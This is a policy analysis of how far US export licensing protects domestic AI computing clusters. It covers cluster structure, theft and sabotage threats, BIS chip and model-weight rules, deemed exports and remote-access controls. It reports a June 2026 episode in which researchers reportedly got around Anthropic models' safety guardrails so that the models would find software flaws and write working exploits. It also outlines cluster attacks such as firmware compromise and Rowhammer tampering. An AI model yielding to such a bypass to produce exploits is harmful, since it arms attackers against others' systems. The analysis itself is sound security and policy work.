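# How far export controls protect a country's own AI computing clusters from foreign threats

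## What an AI cluster holds and what an export license controls

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. In recent years the United States has extended them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, chiefly to limit how many of the best ones reach China. Many of the chips that stay in the United States go into AI clusters, which are large groups of chips in one or more data centers, networked to work as one machine. A foreign state that cannot buy such chips, or that wants what an American company has made with them, may try to break into a domestic cluster, spy on it or damage it. Officials justify export controls on national security grounds, and national security includes the safety of these clusters. How much the controls protect the clusters depends on what a cluster contains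 and what a license governs.

### The parts of a cluster

The United States is the main case because most of the world's AI computing power is there. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts its share of high-performance AI computing at around 75 percent in 2025, compared with less than 5 percent for the European Union. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips, or more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity.

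*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the servers. A server often carries several accelerators, chips specialized for AI work, with very fast memory in the same package. Short links join the accelerators within a rack, and a high-speed network joins the racks. The network matters as much as the chips because the accelerators must keep exchanging results during training. A single failed server can therefore halt a run that has gone on for weeks, so operators save the state of the model at intervals in files called checkpoints. The storage zone keeps the training data and the models. The access zone is where users log in and transfer data, and where a gateway receives customers' requests. Administrators run the system from the management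 zone, where they schedule jobs, watch for faults and keep security logs.

An AI cluster has too many servers to manage by hand, so each one has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard that works independently of the operating system. Through it, an administrator can restart the server remotely, change how it boots and replace its firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. An intruder who takes control of it gains the same powers, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and other software above it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) singles out the management systems because a compromise there can spread across the cluster.

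An AI cluster also has a site and perimeter, power and cooling equipment with its own control systems, suppliers and staff. Guo and Tomlinson leave most of this to a separate effort, though an attacker could target any of it. Insiders such as employees, contractors and administrators already have legitimate access. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders.

### What a foreign state might want from it

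Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich expect states such as China and Russia to aim to steal intellectual property or to sabotage AI systems on which armies, industries or critical infrastructure depend. Their study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

The most obvious thing to steal is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Grunewald and Gershovich estimate that a frontier model's weights represent an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and labor. The files run to terabytes, which makes them awkward to move out unnoticed and impossible to memorize. But the algorithms a company uses to train its models may be short enough to explain in conversation, so an employee can memorize them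 and leave. A thief could also steal a model before its training is finished, because the checkpoints saved for recovery are, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, also portable copies of the model.

Training data is expensive to collect and preserve, and a rival that stole it would avoid that work. Hardware designs are also valuable. Chip makers keep the details of AI hardware secret, and a state that cannot buy the chips freely has an added reason to learn how they work and how an operator powers, cools and connects a hundred thousand of them. The chip designer or the builder holds much of this knowledge, so a spy may learn more there than from the cluster itself.

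Or the state may want nothing out of the cluster except that it stop working.

Security engineers classify these harms by the property an attack destroys. One such property is confidentiality, which means that only people the owner authorizes can read the data. An intruder who copies the model's weights out through the management network breaks confidentiality, and the owner may not notice because the model keeps running as before.

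Integrity means that data and machines stay as the owner intended. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighboring rows flip. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which Rowhammer attacks on graphics chips altered AI models and made them substantially less accurate. An operator who finds a corrupted model could mistake this tampering for an accidental fault, because some defective chips pass factory tests and then return wrong results without warning.

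Availability means that the cluster works when its owner needs it. An attack on the cooling system destroys availability without touching any files. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a report that circulated in the Trump White House warned that relatively cheap sabotage could disable today's leading data centers for months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt facility with GB200-generation chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, a three-month outage at a site the size of Abilene would cost more than $1 billion in revenue, not counting repairs or delayed research.

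Protecting one property of a cluster can mean giving up others. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that would only run trained models, and would protect the confidentiality and integrity of weights, algorithms and user data against the most capable states. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response. Few commercial operators would accept those limits unprompted. A company weighs its own losses from a breach, while much of the harm may fall on competitors and on the country's security, and IAPS concludes that private firms are likely to spend too little on defense. That is an argument for some kind of government action, and export licensing is one kind already available to governments.

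### How an export license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US export controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military (or similar) applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the obligations of an American company that wants to sell AI servers to a firm abroad depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

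The company starts by classifying the server. It finds the matching entry on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). It may do this without official help, but it is responsible for any mistakes, and a wrong classification does not excuse it from needing a license. The entry lists the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The company then looks up those reasons and the server's destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X in the relevant cell means that the sale needs a license, unless a standing exception in the regulations applies.

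Even when the cell is empty, certain buyers and uses can trigger a license requirement, an approach known as end-use control. A product that can be exported freely to one customer may need a license, or be prohibited, for another customer in the same city.

If the company needs a license, it applies to BIS. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, officials have 90 days to resolve the case or refer it to the President. Within the first nine days, BIS checks the classification and, unless it can decide alone, sends the file to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't reply is treated as having no objection. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal through a series of committees and ultimately to the President. Officials may also run a pre-license check to establish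 who the recipient is and whether the application is truthful. If the customer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

Before refusing a license, BIS sends a notice of intent to deny that gives its reasons, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. An approved license generally lasts four years, and for physical goods it caps the quantity and value. A license may also carry conditions, which the holder must give in writing to everyone they bind. BIS can suspend or revoke a license without notice.

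How readily reviewers approve a license depends on policy. Before 2026, they reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regarded as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Since January 2026, they have reviewed applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, and an independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips to confirm that they are within the permitted specifications.

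Exporting without a required license, or breaking a license's terms, carries a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Without a criminal trial, BIS can bar the violator from exporting and impose a fine of $374,474 (the figure for 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports to China, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). By its own count, BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million the year before. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's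 *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

Congress wrote the Act to restrict exports that could contribute significantly to another country's military potential. For chips, the particular worry, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, is that China applies commercial advances in semiconductors and AI to military ends. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says the chip rules aim to restrict China's ability to obtain the advanced chips on which AI development depends. The achievements BIS lists under its mission to "safeguard sensitive U.S. goods, software, and technology" are penalties on exporters and new restrictions on exports, not protections for clusters. On these terms, chip controls succeed if rivals can compute less than they otherwise would, even if those rivals also steal American models.

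### Outward transfers and inward attacks

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The licensing procedure assumes a sender who knows what is leaving and will ask permission to avoid the risk of prison. The one large domestic extension of this definition is the "deemed export", which occurs when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country. In that case too, the holder decides whether to share and can apply for a license first.

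Someone who breaks into a domestic cluster from outside does not apply for an export license. If a foreign intelligence officer logs in with an administrator's stolen password, the reviewers in four departments have no application to review. Copying model weights to a server abroad arguably "transmits" them out of the United States, which would make it an illegal export. That would give prosecutors another charge, but it would not make the copying any harder, and the officer may never enter a place where an American court can reach them.

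Smugglers do not apply for licenses either, but export controls still catch some of them because smuggling servers requires buying them from a supplier, moving them through ports, and usually getting help from someone in the United States. Each step gives investigators something to find. Stolen weights, by contrast, travel as network traffic. Sabotage is even further from what a license covers, since an attacker who corrupts a training run or shuts down the cooling takes nothing out of the country.

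The cluster's owner is also largely outside the export control system. An American company that buys American-designed chips for a data center in Texas isn't exporting anything, so it doesn't need an export license. BIS therefore can't require better security as a condition of a license.

Licensing might still protect domestic clusters indirectly. Weights are useless without chips to run them on, so a rival with few chips could get less out of a stolen model and would have less computing power for AI-assisted attacks. Governments can also write security requirements into export licenses, and a company that meets them in its data centers abroad might adopt the same practices at home. IAPS proposes a security standard for AI data centers that governments could build into their export requirements, and the use of export licenses to discourage operators from sourcing key components in China.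 The deemed-export rules affect who may learn controlled technology inside American companies and universities, which matters if an insider is the source of a leak. Penalties may also deter an employee or front company within reach of the law, even if they don't deter the foreign intelligence service that recruited them.

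## Which attacks on a domestic cluster licensing law covers

Since October 2022, BIS has rewritten its rules on AI chips several times, and for almost two years it also had a rule on model weights that it never enforced. Nearly all of this law concerns what leaves the United States, but parts of it apply to people and machines inside the country. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used this law to make an American company withdraw two models worldwide.

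### The chip rules

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring a license to send the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. Nvidia then designed chips for Chinese customers with slower connections to other chips, which put them just outside the rule's definition of a restricted chip. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened that definition. The new definition relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

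From November 17, 2023, licensing depended on a buyer's ownership as well as its address. A seller needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company was therefore treated like a company in Beijing. This requirement became uncertain in 2025, when BIS replaced it with a broader one and then announced that it would not enforce the replacement. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that sellers still needed the license. Until further notice, the guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centers, a term BIS didn't define, keep using chips they had obtained without a license.

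Export law doesn't stop a Chinese-owned company from owning an AI cluster in the United States, although other laws, such as those on foreign investment, might. The guidance applies to Chinese-headquartered buyers in any country, but the seller needs a license only for an export, a reexport or a "transfer (in-country)". A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the regulations define a transfer as a change of user or use within a single foreign country. A Chinese-owned company that buys servers in Ohio and installs them in Virginia does none of these things. Neither does a Taiwanese factory that ships chips to Virginia, since that is an import into the United States.

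BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, has the same limit. It requires a license when a seller knows that chips will go to a data center that rents a significant amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", while its background section refers to data centers "wherever located". The broader phrase makes little difference to a cluster in Virginia, because the license requirement still applies to an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad. BIS's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the target as data centers "in third countries".

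In the November rule, BIS warns that a rival with enough computing power could train models for "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft" and weapons development. American clusters are obvious targets for the first three, so protection from such attacks is among BIS's reasons for limiting chips. The rule is meant to provide that protection by leaving the attacker with less computing power, and it places no requirements on the operator of the cluster under attack.

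### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended chip licensing to most of the world and introduced BIS's first control on model weights, creating a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for those of certain advanced models.

According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control applied to closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computational operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would do 10²⁰ operations per second and reach that threshold in about 12 days. BIS excluded models whose weights anyone could download. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best of those open models,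 even if they had passed the threshold. As open models improved, some closed models would therefore have been released from control.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company would have needed a license or an exception to send controlled weights abroad. One exception let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send weights to their own facilities outside the embargoed countries, if those facilities met specified security guidelines. The rule also covered weights produced abroad in a data center equipped with controlled chips based on American technology, including weights that had since been fine-tuned or compressed.

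As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe them, these security conditions applied only to advanced American models stored outside the United States. A company could have kept the same weights on a badly protected server in Virginia without breaching the rule.

The provision that came closest to covering a domestic cluster was a new "red flag", BIS's term for a warning sign that a seller should investigate. It applied to cloud companies that help train a controlled model for a customer that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, outside the United States and its listed allies. Because weights are digital, BIS saw a substantial risk that the customer would send them abroad without a license, and that the cloud company would then have aided a violation. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a license or tell the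 customer to. This could have caught a customer that was careless or lied unconvincingly, but it did not address an intruder copying another customer's model from the same building.

Nobody ever had to comply with ECCN 4E091. The AI Diffusion Rule, which included it, took effect on January 13, 2025, but most companies had until May 15 to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Before that date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Baker McKenzie reports that GAO later concluded BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required, but this changed nothing for exporters in practice. The classification remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it along with other parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

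Its removal changes how the law treats stolen weights. Copying a file to a server abroad may well be an export, but an export is illegal only if it needed a license. Software and technology with no classification of their own can go to most countries without a license, unless a control on the end use or the recipient applies. One such control covers military-intelligence organizations in countries including China and Russia. A prosecutor could try to use it against a thief who worked for a Chinese military intelligence unit, but it would be harder to use against one who worked for a civilian ministry or a private company.

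Weights may also not count as "technology" at all. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and a chatbot's weights don't obviously fit that definition. ECCN 4E091 settled the question for the largest closed models by listing them, and BIS has put nothing in its place.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to export its newly released AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any country. It also needed one to give any foreign national access to them, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

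Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes public reports on the background. Another American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. Users who knew the method could have the models look for unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

The order concerned foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from American ones at short notice. It therefore disabled both models for all customers on the day of the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

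Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a particular company that certain exports need a license. Such a letter needs no published rule and takes effect at once. An ordinary license application may go to several departments, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this order went through no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

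Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the control on military-intelligence users, under which BIS can require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials said they feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or another country of concern could deploy the models.

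Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some basis, but they are more doubtful about the order's reach. The military-intelligence control names specific countries, while the order covered every foreign person. Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Most customers never receive a copy of a model, because they send it questions over the internet and get answers back.

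BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no code or controlled technology is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

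On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The government also approved its use by a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed fully restricted for a few more days, until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode lasted less than three weeks, and the withdrawal did not settle whether Commerce had the authority it claimed.

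The order did very little to secure the weights, which stayed on Anthropic's servers when the company switched off access. None of the terms that Mayer Brown describes required Anthropic to encrypt the weights, move them or guard them better. A spy who already had an administrator's password could have copied them as easily on June 13 as on June 11. The order may have helped slightly, because Anthropic would have needed a license to send more copies to data centers abroad, which would have limited the number of places a thief could steal them from. For two weeks it also barred foreign employees, who are possible insider threats, from using the models, but the ban also covered any foreign engineers whose job was to protect them.

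The order did restrict the use of the models as weapons. It resembled controls in force since 2022, under which BIS requires licenses to export some hacking tools. Limiting foreign access to such tools could reduce attacks on American clusters. But the same models can also help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers find them, and defenders lost access too, until June 26. Commerce's early exemption for critical infrastructure suggests that officials recognized this problem.

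### Deemed exports

The order applied to Anthropic's own staff through the rule on deemed exports. Under section 734.13 of the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

Technology can be released without a file transfer, through a conversation or a look at equipment that reveals how to make it. Walking past a row of servers usually doesn't reveal that. For many items, BIS controls only the knowledge of how to develop or produce them. Where it also controls knowledge of their "use", that knowledge must cover everything from installation and operation to repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A foreign technician who only runs a server will therefore seldom have received controlled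 technology.

Before an employer shows a foreign engineer something more sensitive, such as a processor design, it must follow much the same steps as an exporter, treating the engineer's country as the destination, and wait for a license if the rules require one. An employer that sponsors the engineer for certain work visas, including the common H-1B, must also certify on the petition whether the job will require such a license. Someone at least has to consider the question before the engineer starts work.

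Many people and much information are exempt:

- Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons, whatever passport they hold.
- Published information is outside the regulations, and so are the contents of ordinary university courses and of research that the researchers intend to publish.
- The rule on deemed exports covers source code but not object code, the compiled form in which a program runs.

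When BIS revised the chip rules in October 2023, it also exempted deemed exports from its new license requirements for advanced-chip technology. An American company might need a license to email certain production details to Shanghai, but not to explain them to a Chinese engineer in its Virginia office. However, older entries on processor technology can still require a license for the same conversation. BIS amended the same section again in November 2026, so an employer would need to check the current wording.

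Model weights are now largely outside the deemed-export system too. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, a company can ordinarily let a foreign engineer work with the weights unless BIS sends it a letter like the one Anthropic received. The main exception is for nationals of a few heavily sanctioned countries.

Deemed export rules are the part of export law that comes closest to a security measure inside a domestic cluster, because they make an employer decide in advance who may learn what. They are a crude protection against spies, since they sort people by citizenship and residence, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American citizen or permanent resident. They also cover knowledge rather than access, and an electrician with the keys to the cooling plant may learn no controlled technology.

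The regulations do encourage one security practice, which is encrypting technology sent abroad. Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology with strong end-to-end encryption doesn't count as exporting it, provided that the company doesn't deliberately store the data in Russia or an embargoed country. A company can thus avoid needing a license to move chip designs between its offices by encrypting them, which also makes them harder to steal on the way. The rule gives companies no incentive to encrypt files that stay on a server at home.

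### Seven events at a cluster in Virginia

Suppose an American company owns a cluster in Virginia, where it trains a closed model and rents out spare capacity. The table shows how the rules in force since November 19, 2026 apply to attacks on the cluster. "Export law" here means the regulations that BIS administers.

| Event | Does export law apply? | Whom does it bind? | Does it prevent or only punish? |
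|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights over the network | Perhaps, if the copy goes abroad and a control on the recipient or a company-specific order covers it | The intruder and any accomplices | Only punishes, and only people within reach of a court |
| An employee carries out designs | Yes, if the designs need a license for the country or person that receives them | The employee and anyone who knowingly helps | Mostly punishes, though compliance rules may limit what the employee can see |
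| A foreign engineer is to see controlled technology | Yes, as a deemed export, unless an exemption applies | The employer | Prevents, if the employer obeys |
| Thieves steal chips and ship them abroad | Not to the theft, but to the shipment if the destination or buyer requires a license | The thieves, shippers and knowing buyers | Mostly punishes, though inspectors may stop a shipment |
| A Chinese-owned firm rents capacity | Usually not, except for certain military, intelligence and weapons uses | The American operator, where an exception applies | Prevents only in those exceptional cases |
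| The operator installs a tampered foreign component | No | Nobody | Neither |
| An attacker disables the power supply | No | Nobody | Neither |

Whether the employee commits an export offense depends on which designs they take. Detailed production information for an advanced AI chip would probably need a license to go to China, so flying there with it on a laptop without one would be an offense. The layout of the cooling pipes may have no classification of its own and need no license. The same is true of a clever way of training models, which may be worth more than either. In these cases a prosecutor would turn to trade secret law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government, even if BIS has never classified the secret and it has not left the country.

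That Act would also cover the stolen weights if the company had taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The laws against computer intrusion would cover them too. Export law adds little for a prosecutor here.

Thieves who ship stolen chips abroad may also break export law, depending on the destination and the buyer. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to several groups of countries that raise security concerns, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass the chips on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries. A shipment to a German buyer might need no license unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company. If the shipment is illegal, another rule forbids anyone who knows about it from buying, storing, transporting or servicing the chips.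 This makes stolen chips harder to sell and so perhaps a little less attractive to steal, but it doesn't return the servers to the operator in Virginia.

The Chinese-owned tenant in the table can usually train a model in Virginia on the same chips that it would need a license to receive in China. This is because BIS has held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not in itself subject to the export regulations. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November rule narrows that position considerably without overturning it. The narrowing concerns chips that go to data centers abroad. The tenant can usually take the finished weights home too, now that ECCN 4E091 no longer exists.

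A separate control restricts what Americans may do, even at home, to support foreign military intelligence or the development of weapons of mass destruction. An operator who knows that a tenant is training a model for Chinese military intelligence needs a license to keep helping. BIS issued a policy statement in May 2025 on how its controls may apply to the training of AI models. The control concerns what the tenant will do with the computing power, so the risk that the tenant might use its account to attack another tenant's data on the same machines is a matter for the cluster's own security staff.

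US export licensing does not cover the tampered component because it is entering the country. If a Chinese factory puts malicious firmware in a power controller and ships it to Virginia, the shipment is an export under Chinese law and an import under American law. BIS can regulate some such imports, but it does so under the ICTS rules on technology supplied by foreign adversaries, which are separate from export licensing.

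Prosecutors would again rely on other laws for an attack on the power supply. A foreign state might hack a substation's control system or pay someone to set fire to a transformer. Both are serious crimes, but neither involves an export from the United States.

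## Conditions attached to licenses: data center security, remote customers and domestic chip supply

Export law covers few of the attacks on a cluster in Virginia, but if the cluster's owner also wants to ship chips to Malaysia or Brazil, it may need a license from BIS, which can attach conditions. BIS has no direct authority over how a company in Abu Dhabi guards its server rooms, but it can refuse the next shipment of chips if the company breaks the license conditions. AI operators are especially vulnerable to this pressure because they buy new hardware every year or two and rely on it to expand.

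The government has less power to impose conditions if the buyer can get comparable chips elsewhere, or if the government wants the sale as much as the buyer does. The law firm Miller Chevalier says that in 2025 and the first half of 2026 the government increasingly used export controls for foreign policy, rather than mainly for national security. A government that wants a trade deal may give up a security condition to get it.

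### Security conditions for data centers abroad

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, contained a detailed security code for data centers. Operators that accepted the code could apply to become "validated end users", which would have let them receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could apply for a "universal" status that covered their data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Other companies could apply one country at a time, with a ceiling on their computing power in each. The ceiling was to rise from the equivalent of about 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 320,000 in 2027.

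The code, as BIS wrote it, included these obligations:

- Accredited outside assessors had to certify every year that the data centers met standards based on those for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data.
- The rooms with the servers could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, or the site needed an intrusion detection system on its perimeter with a 15-minute response time.
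- The operator needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering.
- People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country could not have unescorted access. Those who had worked for companies from these countries needed extra vetting.
- The operator had to report any theft, loss or tampering during shipment to BIS within 30 days.

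The code also required operators to give model weights the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and to keep the weights of controlled models on devices that no other organization used. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface with direct or indirect access to the weights. If an interface was fast enough for the whole model to leak through it within six months, the operator could use it only to offer a narrow, carefully reviewed service, such as answering users' questions.

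Six months is a demanding standard, because a 2-terabyte model would leak in that time at about 127 kilobytes per second, slower than most home internet connections. Nearly every useful connection to such a model would therefore have needed the stricter treatment. An intruder who got past it would still have had to copy slowly or risk setting off an alarm, and a theft that takes months gives defenders many chances to notice.

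These measures would have protected facilities abroad, but they could also have helped American developers at home. A developer that serves customers in Singapore may keep a copy of its weights there to give them faster answers, and a thief needs only one copy. In an invented example, a developer keeps the same weights at one site in Virginia and four abroad, and each site has an independent 2 percent chance per year of having them stolen. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If better security cuts the risk at each foreign site to 0.5 percent, the total falls to about 3.9 percent. Virginia accounts for about half of the remaining risk, and improvements abroad can't bring the total below 2 percent.

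The example likely overstates how much the conditions help, because it assumes that attackers don't react. A foreign intelligence service would probably look for the weakest site. If the foreign sites became much harder to enter, it might put more effort into the one in Virginia.

Some obligations would also have applied to a company's operations at home. To get validated status, a company and all its parents and subsidiaries had to show that they were free of Chinese ownership, control or influence that could compromise them. Because this test covered the whole company, it would have included the owner of the cluster in Virginia. A condition that the company stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers would also have applied at home.

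It is less clear whether the physical and cybersecurity rules would have applied at home. BIS wrote that "the VEU's datacenters" had to comply, and did not expressly exclude those in the United States. Read literally, this would have required an American cloud company to secure its buildings in Virginia before it could use the status to ship chips to Malaysia. But the surrounding provisions mostly concern facilities that receive exports, and the special rule on storing weights did not impose the security code on sites in the United States or the listed allies. Nobody had to settle the question. The ambiguity suggests a way for BIS to influence domestic security. Many of the companies with the largest clusters at home also want chips abroad, and a future rule could make their access to chips abroad depend on how they protect their domestic clusters.

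The rule would also have influenced where companies put their chips. An American company with universal status could have kept no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States, no more than a quarter outside the United States and the listed allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates, for example. This would have kept more chips within reach of American police and courts, but also made the domestic clusters larger targets.

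The Trump administration replaced this general code with separate deals. In May 2025 it announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The Emirates also agreed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. That November, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, with each allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both companies had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements.

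The Commerce Department didn't publish those requirements in full, so outsiders can't compare them with those in the AI Diffusion Rule or check whether the companies comply. It is also unclear how the department would respond to a violation. In July 2026 BIS announced that Commerce had eased export controls for the Emirates. Good locks and careful vetting would protect the Gulf sites against only some threats, and attackers have since struck data centers in the region.

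The Emirati investment promise is more directly relevant to domestic clusters than the security terms are. It could pay for more American computing capacity and give foreign investors a stake in it. Whether that stake creates a security risk depends on what rights the investors get, which is a matter for the government's foreign investment reviews rather than for an export license.

Congress considered a similar bargain in the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill mainly meant to give American buyers first access to chips. It included an exemption for trusted American companies sending chips to their own data centers abroad. To qualify, a company would have had to meet security standards, stay below a limit on ownership by entities from countries of concern, and submit to regular audits. As with the AI Diffusion Rule, the ownership limit would also have covered the owners of the company's domestic data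 centers, while the security standards were aimed at its overseas operations.

BIS asks for much less when chips go to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), its January rule on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, requires exporters to describe the physical security at the customer's site. The rule's summary refers to recipients that have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures", but the regulation sets no minimum standard for those procedures. Better security at a data center in Shanghai might prevent someone from stealing the chips and passing them to the Chinese military, but it would not protect model weights stored in Virginia unless an American developer also kept a copy in Shanghai.

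### Chinese customers who rent chips

Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting them over a network. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how they can rent from data centers in third countries or in the United States. Both routes were legal as of May 2026, when the article appeared.

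There is good evidence for the first route. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models partly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

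Much less is known about Chinese companies that rent computing power inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but that most prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence at home. American intelligence agencies may require cloud providers in the United States to hand over information on foreigners abroad, so a Chinese company that trains a model in Virginia has to consider that the US government might be monitoring it.

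BIS could long have used license conditions to restrict remote access through foreign data centers, which need American chips. According to Tan, it chose not to, probably because officials didn't see remote access as an imminent threat. The November 2026 rule on remote access changed that by adding section 744.24 to the export regulations. The section's license requirement depends on whether the data center provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country.

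"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so fewer than 340 would be enough. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would exceed the threshold about sevenfold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s about 45-fold.

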